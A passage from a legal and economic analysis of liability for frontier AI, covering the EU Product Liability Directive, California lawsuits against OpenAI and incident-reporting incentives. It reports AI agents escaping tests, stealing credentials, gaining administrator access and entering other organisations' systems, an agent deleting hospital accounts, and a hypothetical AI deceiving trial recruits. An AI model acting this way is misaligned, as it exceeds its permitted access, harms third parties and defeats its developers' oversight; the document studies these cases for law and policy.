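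Models already on sale therefore start out under the 1985 rules, but a software update can bring them under the new rules if it is a substantial modification, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. Unless product safety law sets its own test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the hazard. An update that lets a chatbot operate its user's computer might qualify, but one that shortens its answers would not.

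### What makes a model defective

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can presume some of these points in technically complex cases. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including these:

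- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse;
- whether it can learn or acquire new features after release;
- how it is likely to interact with other products;
- which safety and cybersecurity requirements apply to it;
- whether an authority or the manufacturer has recalled it.

Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer could not escape liability by showing that nobody programmed its agent to delete a customer's files. Warning customers that agents make mistakes would not help much either, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

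If the AI Office ordered a recall, a court would consider it but could not presume a defect from the recall alone. Developers can also release a safer model without conceding that the old one was defective, because the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

Deciding how much safety people can expect from a general-purpose model is hard. People expect a car's brakes to work every time, but most users know that a chatbot is sometimes wrong. A court would have to decide how often an agent may make a dangerous mistake before it counts as defective, and the directive gives no figure. Comparable models from other developers would probably be the most useful evidence. But if they all made the same mistake about as often, a developer could argue that the public had no reason to expect better.

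Information does not count as a product under the directive, which could also matter. In the case of the man who died after a chatbot told him that his chest pain was harmless, the developer might argue that the answer was information, like a passage in a medical book. The man's family could reply that the product was the software that produced the answer, and that, according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". The family has the better argument, because the directive's examples of information are things like e-books and source code, and a wider exclusion would leave very little liability for chatbots.

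### Who can claim, and for what

Any natural person who suffers damage can claim compensation, whether or not they used the product. Heirs can take over a claim, as can an insurer that has already paid the victim. National law determines whether people harmed indirectly, such as relatives, have their own claim.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It sets no minimum loss, and member states may not cap compensation.

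These categories only partly match the harms that make an incident serious under the AI Act:

| Harm listed in the AI Act | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Yes, and the injury does not have to be serious |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Only for people who are injured or whose own property or private data is damaged |
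| Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Not for discrimination or loss of privacy as such |
| Serious harm to property | Yes, if it belongs to a person who does not use it only for work |
| Serious harm to the environment | Only through harm to someone's health or property |

In the hospital example, an agent deleted accounts that the network depended on. The two patients with longer stays could claim compensation if the delay had injured them, and so could the heirs of the patient who died. If the developer's model was defective, they could recover the whole amount from the developer, even though the contractor's vague instruction contributed to the harm. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault can.

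The hospital itself could not claim for its network or lost records. The women whom the recruitment model rejected could not claim either, because discrimination is not covered damage. They would have to rely on equal-treatment law.

The directive restricts claims for data more than claims for other property. Suppose an agent ruins a freelancer's laptop, which she uses both privately and for work. She can claim for the laptop but not for the files she uses for work, even if she also uses some of them privately. She also can't claim for files she can restore from a backup at no cost.

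### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability if it proves one of several facts set out in Article 11:

- it never placed the product on the market or put it into service;
- the defect probably did not exist when the product was released;
- complying with a legal requirement caused the defect;
- nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge;
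- as the maker of a component, it was following the instructions of the company that made the whole product, or that company's design was to blame.

The first defence matters most for accidents during testing, because a developer can usually show that it had not released an experimental model. An internal test in California would not count as "putting into service" either, because that term means the first commercial use of a product in the EU.

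The second defence is of little use to a developer that runs its own model. It does not apply if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from a failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Developers will probably rely on the fourth defence more often, because even they cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. But the court must consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, including while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, rather than what the company itself knew. After the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody could have known agents sometimes break out of tests. The defence might still succeed for a kind of behaviour that no researcher had seen. Member states can restrict or remove this defence, but new rules that do so must apply only to specific kinds of product and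 be justified by the public interest.

A developer cannot exclude its liability in its terms of use. Victims must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### What a company has to prove under national law

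The directive leaves claims based on contract or fault to each member state. As far as is publicly known, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered a break-in, so a European company in its position would have to sue for fault. The details vary by country, but the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that this fault caused the claimant a loss the law protects against.

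Fault means intention or negligence. A court assessing negligence would ask what a careful developer would have done. The claimant could point to the unusual communications that OpenAI's team reportedly noticed in May, two months before the intrusion. OpenAI could reply that its agents got in through a previously unknown flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. That reply may not be enough, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could find such flaws and so had reason to expect that they might.

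Whether the law protects against the loss depends heavily on the country. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects life, health, property and a few similar rights, but not purely financial interests. A company could probably recover the cost of repairing servers that an agent damaged, but would find it harder to claim for data that the agent only copied, or for customers who left because they lost confidence. German courts also protect businesses against interference aimed directly at their operations, which might cover an attack that shut a platform down.

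Section 823(2) also allows a claim if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. Germany's hacking offences are such laws, but they require intent, and a developer whose agents broke out against its wishes did not intend the attack. A claimant might instead rely on Article 55 of the AI Act, but the outcome would be uncertain because the article concerns large-scale risks to the EU and does not clearly give individual companies any rights.

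French law is more generous to claimants. Under Article 1240 of the Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it. This includes purely financial loss if the loss is certain and follows directly from the fault. Article 1242 also makes people liable without fault for things in their custody. Lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing" and whether a developer still has custody of an agent that has escaped its control.

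The claimant also has to prove that the developer's carelessness led to what the agent did. It may be easy to prove that OpenAI's agents broke into a server but much harder to prove that they would have failed if staff had responded to a warning two months earlier. The developer has most of the evidence on the second point.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission tried to address this problem in September 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. The directive would have kept national fault requirements but made it easier to link fault to the harm. It would also have covered harm to companies, which the Product Liability Directive does not.

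The proposal contained two main changes. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. They could also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, if the claimant showed three things:

1. The defendant breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The breach probably influenced what the system did or failed to do.
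3. What the system did or failed to do caused the damage.

The defendant could then have tried to rebut the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the court would have applied it only if proving the link was excessively difficult for the claimant.

The proposal would have helped a company like Hugging Face only a little. The agents were not part of a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The company could have asked the court to presume that poor isolation or monitoring led to the attack, but it would still have had to prove that the isolation or monitoring was negligent. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who assessed the proposal for the European Parliament in 2024, recommended extending it to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

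In February 2025 the European Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. It withdrew the proposal later that year. Technology industry associations had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough and that a third law would add uncertainty. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the proposal would not have created uniform rules because each member state would have implemented it differently.

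Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led its work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. He argued that it would leave companies with differing national rules that favoured the largest firms. Consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission to draft new liability rules.

Withdrawing the directive left all the existing differences between countries in place. Virkkunen was right that a directive would have left differences too, but that is a better argument for a regulation than for having no common rules.

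### LASST's suit against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Constantin, *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the hack, and that they stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and got into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

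The anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer or data sue for damages, but LASST owned neither. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another law. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST argues that it did, because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, provided the costs are separate from those of the lawsuit itself. OpenAI can still dispute that LASST had any such costs.

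LASST wants a court order rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not allow. The order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The ban on unauthorised access mostly repeats existing law, but under the order another break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) that he hoped an order would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

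The main difficulty is that the anti-hacking law covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what the agents were doing. LASST alleges that the agents themselves acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". To support the second allegation, it points out that OpenAI disabled the safeguards against risky cyber activity and gave the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended.

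The second argument is stronger because courts regularly decide whether managers deliberately ignored an obvious risk, whereas finding that software knew something and attributing that knowledge to a company would be new. But disabling a safeguard for a test is common, and the Code expects it, so LASST will probably have to show that OpenAI ignored signs that agents were getting out.

OpenAI called Hugging Face "a serious incident" but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit".

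### California's rule on autonomous AI

LASST's complaint also relies on California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Constantin reports that, according to LASST, lawmakers passed it after warnings that AI could act outside human control.

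Without the rule, OpenAI might have argued that its agents were the real cause of the break-in, much as a company can sometimes avoid paying for harm caused by an independent person's unexpected act. The rule bars that argument. The EU reaches a similar result for defective products by holding manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour.

The section does not make a developer automatically liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove every part of its claim. The defendant can also still present evidence about causation, what it could have foreseen and the fault of others. OpenAI could therefore argue that none of its employees knew about the attack. LASST might object that this amounts to the forbidden defence, but a court would probably allow the argument, because knowledge is part of what LASST has to prove under the anti-hacking law.

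### The state's suit

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the same court as LASST.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims. One is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. The other is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading customers and the public about safety.

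Both claims depend on what OpenAI knew. According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta contrasts this with the company's public assurances that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

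The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. For the nuisance claim, the state has to show that the testing interferes substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights, even though most Californians have not noticed any effect. The state can cite a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. But the lead was already in people's houses, and OpenAI can argue that the state is mainly worried about attacks that have not happened.

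The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the practices. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement to every Californian customer, one statement to each of a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

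OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the intrusion the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. The reply may help OpenAI in a dispute about what a reasonable developer would have done, but it does not address the allegation that the company misled the public.

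By mid-November 2026, no ruling had been reported in either case. If OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the suits, the judge will first decide whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach of the law. The court would examine the evidence only later.

### What the state's investigation brought out

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28. Either figure is roughly a third of the total.

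In the reply that Boone quotes, OpenAI did not dispute the numbers. They are still a court opponent's allegations, and it is unclear what OpenAI counted as losing control. The same total may include both the attack on Hugging Face and an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to reach. A broader definition can produce a far higher number, and Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents.

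Some of the incidents were clearly serious. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, lists several from the complaint:

- Agents obtained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.
- They took data from Australian government websites.
- They entered the systems of other organisations, dozens of which OpenAI has since warned.
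- In some of those systems, they reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta says that, despite the state's subpoena, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says it instead sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint therefore gives a total but does not describe most of the incidents.

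### Who could recover what after the intrusion

Hugging Face's most likely losses are the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems, plus any lost business. The company said in a statement reported by Xinhua that agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages.

The new Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, even if the attack had happened after 8 December 2026, because Hugging Face is not a natural person and uses its servers and data for work. OpenAI could also show that it had never placed the internal research model on the market, and it might argue the same about the test version of the released model.

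The owners of the five datasets would have the same problem. Even a private individual could not claim, because the directive covers destroyed or corrupted data and treats leaks separately. If a dataset contained personal data, the people concerned might be able to claim compensation under the GDPR.

National fault law in the EU probably does not apply to the real case either. An EU court would normally use the law of the country where the damage occurred, and Hugging Face is an American company. If it were German and had its servers in Germany, it could probably recover the cost of repairs and of finding out what the agents had changed, provided it proved negligence. In France, it would have a better chance of recovering lost business as well.

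Hugging Face could bring its own claim under California's anti-hacking law. That law allows the owner of a computer system to recover its losses, including the reasonable costs of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged anything. Hugging Face would face the same dispute as LASST over whether OpenAI acted knowingly, but not LASST's problem with standing.

| Who | EU product liability | Fault law, if the victim were German or French | California law |
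|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nothing | Repair and investigation costs if it proves negligence; lost business more easily in France | Damages, if it sues and proves that OpenAI acted knowingly |
| Owners of the copied datasets | Nothing | Little in Germany for mere copying; provable losses in France | Damages for provable losses, on the same condition |
| LASST | Nothing | Nothing | A court order, but no damages |
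| State of California | Nothing | Nothing | Court orders, penalties and OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices |

Hugging Face, whose servers the agents attacked, is unlikely to recover its costs through either of the two existing lawsuits. LASST is not asking for money. The state is asking for restitution, but restitution returns what a defendant has taken from someone, and OpenAI never received the money that Hugging Face spent on repairs. A customer who paid OpenAI because of a misleading promise about safety would have a better claim to restitution than Hugging Face.

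## What prior duties and liability each do better

Compensation is only one purpose of liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to prevent them, and prevention is the aim of Article 55 too. The standard comparison of the two approaches comes from the legal economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. He identified four factors that decide which works better:

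- Knowledge. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than a regulator does.
- Ability to pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets.
- The chance of escaping suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may have lost too little to justify the cost of suing.
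- Administrative cost. Courts have work only after an accident, whereas a regulator also has to supervise companies that never cause one.

Liability suits a case like a tree falling on a neighbour's garage. The owner knows the tree better than any authority could, can probably pay for the damage, and cannot hide whose tree it was. Regulation suits a case like asbestos, because the disease appears decades later, is hard to trace to one company, and can cost more than that company owns. Shavell concluded that the law already uses liability and regulation in roughly this way.

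### When a company cannot pay or may not be sued

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines.

Suppose an escape would damage five million machines at €2,000 each, or €10 billion in total, and has a 1 percent chance of happening. For €20 million, the developer could halve that chance by isolating its tests better. The expected loss would fall from €100 million to €50 million, so the precaution is well worth its price.

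A developer with assets of €2 billion cannot pay more than that, so its own expected loss would fall only from €20 million to €10 million. If it considered only its finances, it would not spend €20 million to save €10 million.

The chance of escaping suit weakens the incentive further. Someone who lost €2,000 would hardly hire a lawyer alone, and may never find out where the worm came from. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, combined both problems in one formula. The company chooses the spending on precautions, x, that minimises

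x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the company's assets. For society as a whole, the cost is simply x + p(x) · h. The two are the same only if victims always sue and the company can always pay.

| Developer's assets | Chance of a suit | Expected damages saved | Does it pay €20 million for the precaution? |
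|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 100% | €50 million | Yes |
| €10 billion | 30% | €15 million | No |
| €5 billion | 100% | €25 million | Yes |
| €5 billion | 50% | €12.5 million | No |
| €2 billion | 100% | €10 million | No |
| €2 billion | 50% | €5 million | No |

Courts could make up for accidents that never lead to a suit by raising damages in those that do. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives the rule as multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the probability of a suit. If only 30 percent of such accidents led to a suit, a court would have to award about 3.3 times the harm. For the worm, damages would be €33 billion, which none of the developers in the table could pay. The correction works only when the harm is small compared with the company's assets.

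A rule that requires better isolation avoids both problems because it applies regardless of how much the developer owns or whether anyone sues. Its weakness is that the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is. In a 1983 paper, Shavell gave an example of companies whose accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, where the regulator knows only that range. The best uniform rule makes every company spend $86.12 on precautions, which is too much for companies whose accidents would cost less than $55,000 and too little for the rest.

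Liability alone did better than this rule when companies had assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued. Combining the two did better still, and the legal minimum could then fall to $70, because most companies spent more than that for fear of paying damages. With assets of $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability was too weak to add anything, and the best minimum went back up to $86.12.

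*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports combining prior duties and liability when money can only partly compensate for the harm, as with death or serious injury.

### When nobody knows what a court will demand

The worm example assumes that a developer always has to pay if victims sue. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if the court finds that it took too little care, and it can't be sure beforehand how much care the court will require. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) argues that this uncertainty makes negligence liability inefficient when used alone, and that prior regulation can correct the problem.

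In an earlier version of the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) showed that uncertainty about how a court will rule has two opposite effects. A company that might get away with too little care has less reason to prevent accidents. But every extra precaution also lowers the chance that a court will find the company negligent, which benefits the company beyond the gain in safety. The first effect is stronger when uncertainty is large, because one more precaution hardly changes the likely verdict. When uncertainty is small, a little extra care can make the company almost safe from liability, so it takes more care than is worthwhile.

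Both effects can occur in the worm example, even if the developer can pay the full €10 billion and victims always sue. If its lawyers put the chance of losing at 30 percent with or without better isolation, the isolation saves the developer only €15 million, so it doesn't spend the €20 million on it.

Now suppose the legal standard is almost settled and the developer has already isolated its tests. A further measure costs €10 million and reduces the expected harm from €50 million to €45 million. If it also cuts the chance of losing in court from 30 to 5 percent, the developer's expected damages fall from €15 million to about €2 million. The developer will buy the measure even though it costs more than the harm it prevents.

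In the first situation, a legal minimum helps because it rules out the most lenient standards a court might otherwise have applied. The company then takes more care than it would have, often more than the minimum. In the second situation, a minimum can only add to the excessive care. Where a minimum helps, the best one is below the ideal level of care, because liability leads the company to take the remaining care. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed an additional, mild assumption, which they added.

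Frontier AI is probably in the first situation. The 1987 version gave genetic engineering as its example of large uncertainty, and courts have even less experience with general-purpose models. Fathom, an American advocacy group, objects that judges and juries without technical expertise decide what counted as reasonable care only after someone has been hurt, by which time the field has moved on.

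The Code could make court rulings more predictable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common. A European judge could similarly use the Code when deciding whether a developer was careless.

Kolstad and colleagues' result justifies a fairly undemanding Code only if liability makes companies do more than it requires. In the EU, a company harmed by an AI agent generally has to prove fault under national law. Where liability is that weak, the prior duties have to be stricter.

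### The four factors applied to frontier AI

A developer knows its models, safeguards and test environments far better than the AI Office does, which seems at first to favour liability. But the developer may still not understand why its agents behave as they do, or know whether a rival's agents do the same.

Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. A large developer could easily cover the cost of one break-in, but perhaps not of a worm on millions of machines. In the magazine Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gave the example of a system that kills a million people. Damages on that scale would bankrupt the developer, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the harm was even greater.

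Victims are also less likely to sue than one might expect. If an organisation first learned from OpenAI's warning that agents had entered its systems, it could not have sued before then. Individuals will often know less. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses a model to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved. If a model helps someone interfere in an election, there may be no individual loss to sue over.

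The AI Office has to pay its staff even in a year without incidents, but it supervises only a few providers. Lawsuits are rarer but expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Liability is therefore best suited to harm that the developer can afford to compensate and the victim can trace, such as a break-in at a single company that notices it. For harm that is very large, widely spread or hard to trace, prior duties have the advantage on two of the four factors, the developer's ability to pay and the chance of being sued, and probably on cost as well.

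### Weil's case for strong liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with giving liability only a supporting role. He argues that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on others without bearing the cost, and that the most direct solution is to make them pay. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful.

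Strict liability would remove the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues describe, because courts would no longer have to decide how much care was enough. Weil also expects it to encourage safety research. A developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for new precautions, whereas a negligence rule requires only established ones. Shavell's analysis supports this, since a court can't easily include research in a standard of care.

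Weil would use punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to deal with catastrophes that no company could pay for. They would apply when a system causes limited harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been far worse. He calls these events near misses, but they have victims, unlike near misses under the Code.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial uses deception to recruit 100 people, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each another $20 million.

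Weil acknowledges that American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the ordinary damages. The multiple here would be 200. Someone would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. He replies that regulators need such estimates too, and have to make them before the system has failed and revealed something about the danger.

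Moreover, the award matches the risk only if a case like this is certain to reach court. If the chance is 10 percent, the developer's expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the expected loss. The court could make up the difference by awarding $20 billion, but many developers could not pay that either. Punitive damages greatly reduce the problem of inability to pay but do not remove it.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to release the model. He admits that this is partly prior regulation.

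Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if smaller accidents rarely come before a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Liability also doesn't reward safety research that benefits everyone, as Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability*.

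### The case for putting prior duties first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, partly because a court judgment can take years or even decades. Most viable claims are settled, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harm because they consider unlimited liability unfair.

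Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since gone further. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society depends on developers for this knowledge, so he considers liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants a government body or neutral experts to make sure developers look for risks and reduce them.

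Ramakrishnan would keep liability and strengthen negligence law. Under his proposal, a jury could hear a case when a model behaves much like a criminal, even if the victim has no other evidence that the developer was careless. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

Weil's best argument against prior duties is that regulators know too little to write good rules, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. The Code partly avoids this problem by leaving most of the choices to providers, but the AI Office then needs information from those same providers to judge their choices.

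### Where reporting fits

Reporting mainly helps with the first of Shavell's factors, knowledge, because it can give regulators, courts and insurers information they lack. It does not set a level of safety or compensate anyone.

Shavell extended his 1983 model to a risk with two parts. Only the company knows the first part, while the second is common to all companies and known only to the regulator. The legal minimum for precautions should be higher when the common part is more dangerous. In his example, with liability also in force, the best minimum rose from zero to $70 and then to $81 of spending as that danger increased.

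The AI Office lacks this kind of knowledge at first, but it can build it from reports. A developer sees only its own agents' escapes from tests, but an authority with reports from several developers can see whether their agents share a weakness.

In the worm example, better isolation costs developers €20 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of an escape is above 0.4 percent. Suppose the AI Office believes that the chance is 0.2 percent. Isolation would then prevent only €10 million of expected harm, and requiring it would be a mistake. If incident reports show that the chance is really 1 percent, isolation would prevent €50 million of expected harm, and the AI Office should require it.

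The information in the reports would not be enough by itself. A developer with €2 billion in assets would still save only €10 million by acting on it, so someone has to use the reports to set a requirement.

Incident reports could help courts decide what a careful developer would have done, by showing what developers knew about a danger and which precautions their competitors took. But reports under the AI Act are confidential, so they help a judge or a victim only if the AI Office publishes the lessons or a court obtains the documents.

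According to Shavell, if an insurer can observe how careful a company is, it can charge careless companies more, and the premium gives companies the right incentive. If it can't, it will typically cover only part of the risk, and companies will tend to take too little care. Weil's insurance requirement would therefore work better if insurers could ask developers for their incident records before setting a price.

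### Whether either makes the other unnecessary

The best support for the claim that liability makes reporting unnecessary is the California investigation, which produced the figure of more than 80 incidents at OpenAI. The Commission could already rely on a reporting duty but still had to ask for such a number. A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to investigate them, even if it has no duty to report them.

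But the figure came out through an investigation by the state's attorney general, who could issue a subpoena before suing. Ordinary victims generally have to sue before they can use a subpoena, and they can't sue if they don't know what happened. The figure also became public only in November, months after the attack on Hugging Face.

Even perfect liability would not spread the lessons of an accident, because a developer that has paid for its own mistake has little reason to warn a competitor. In Shavell's extended model, companies that underestimate a common danger take too little care even if they are certain to pay for all the harm. Reporting can correct such underestimates if the AI Office passes on what it learns. Reporting adds much less when an AI agent ruins one person's laptop and the owner knows whom to sue.

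The opposite claim is that companies that meet prior duties should not also face liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes something close to this. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue more generally that courts' mistakes make liability unpredictable and deter useful activity, so it can be better to gather information about risks in advance and base safety standards on it.

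These arguments support replacing some liability with safety standards, but not with reporting. A developer could report every escape on time and still leave its test environment unchanged until the AI Office intervened. Without liability, the victims would have to bear their own losses.

Removing liability could also make the reports worse. In the July attack, by OpenAI's account, the victim knew about the incident before the company that had to report it. Shavell lists the use of victims' information as an advantage of liability, because people who can expect compensation have a reason to find out who harmed them and come forward. Without that prospect, a small company might repair its servers and never contact the developer, which would then have nothing to report.

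## Whether a report can be used against the company that files it

Although liability encourages victims to come forward, it can also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. A good report to the AI Office explains what the model did, which safeguard failed and how often something similar had happened before, all of which a person suing the provider would want to know.

Suppose an AI agent has caused serious harm, and its provider could lose a €100 million lawsuit. The provider puts its chance of losing at 20 percent if it stays silent and 35 percent if it reports, because the report would help the claimant. Filing therefore adds €15 million to its expected damages.

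If it conceals the incident and the truth comes out, the provider risks a fine of €60 million, the maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. Its chance of losing in court also rises to 50 percent, which adds €30 million. A provider that considered only money would report if it put the chance of discovery above 15/90, or about 17 percent. In general, it reports if

r · D < c · (F + s · D)

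where D is the damages, F the fine and c the chance of discovery. Filing raises the chance of losing the lawsuit by r, and discovery after concealment raises it by s.

| Situation | Cost of filing | Cost if concealment comes out | Provider reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | €15 million | €90 million | 17% |
| Filing adds only 5 points to the chance of losing | €5 million | €90 million | 6% |
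| Damages of €1 billion | €150 million | €360 million | 42% |
| Maximum fine of €15 million | €15 million | €45 million | 33% |

As the damages grow, the fine matters less and the last column approaches r/s, which is 50 percent in this example. Companies are therefore most tempted to conceal the worst incidents, although those are also the hardest to hide. Lawmakers can reduce this temptation by making discovery more likely, raising the fine, or lowering the extra legal risk of filing.

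### What protects the company

Signatories of the Code recognise in the preamble to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis argues that the drafters wrote this for ambiguous events, which a provider might otherwise not report because filing looks like admitting fault.

The statement helps a company answer only one argument, that it would not have reported unless it thought it had done something wrong. It does not cover what the report contains. If a provider writes that it never tested a safeguard on user accounts, that sentence is just as damaging whether or not filing counts as an admission. The statement is also part of a voluntary code, so it does not bind a judge, and it does not stop the AI Office from using the report as evidence for a fine. The law firm act legal compares the statement to the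 GDPR, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts that the principle will hold in practice.

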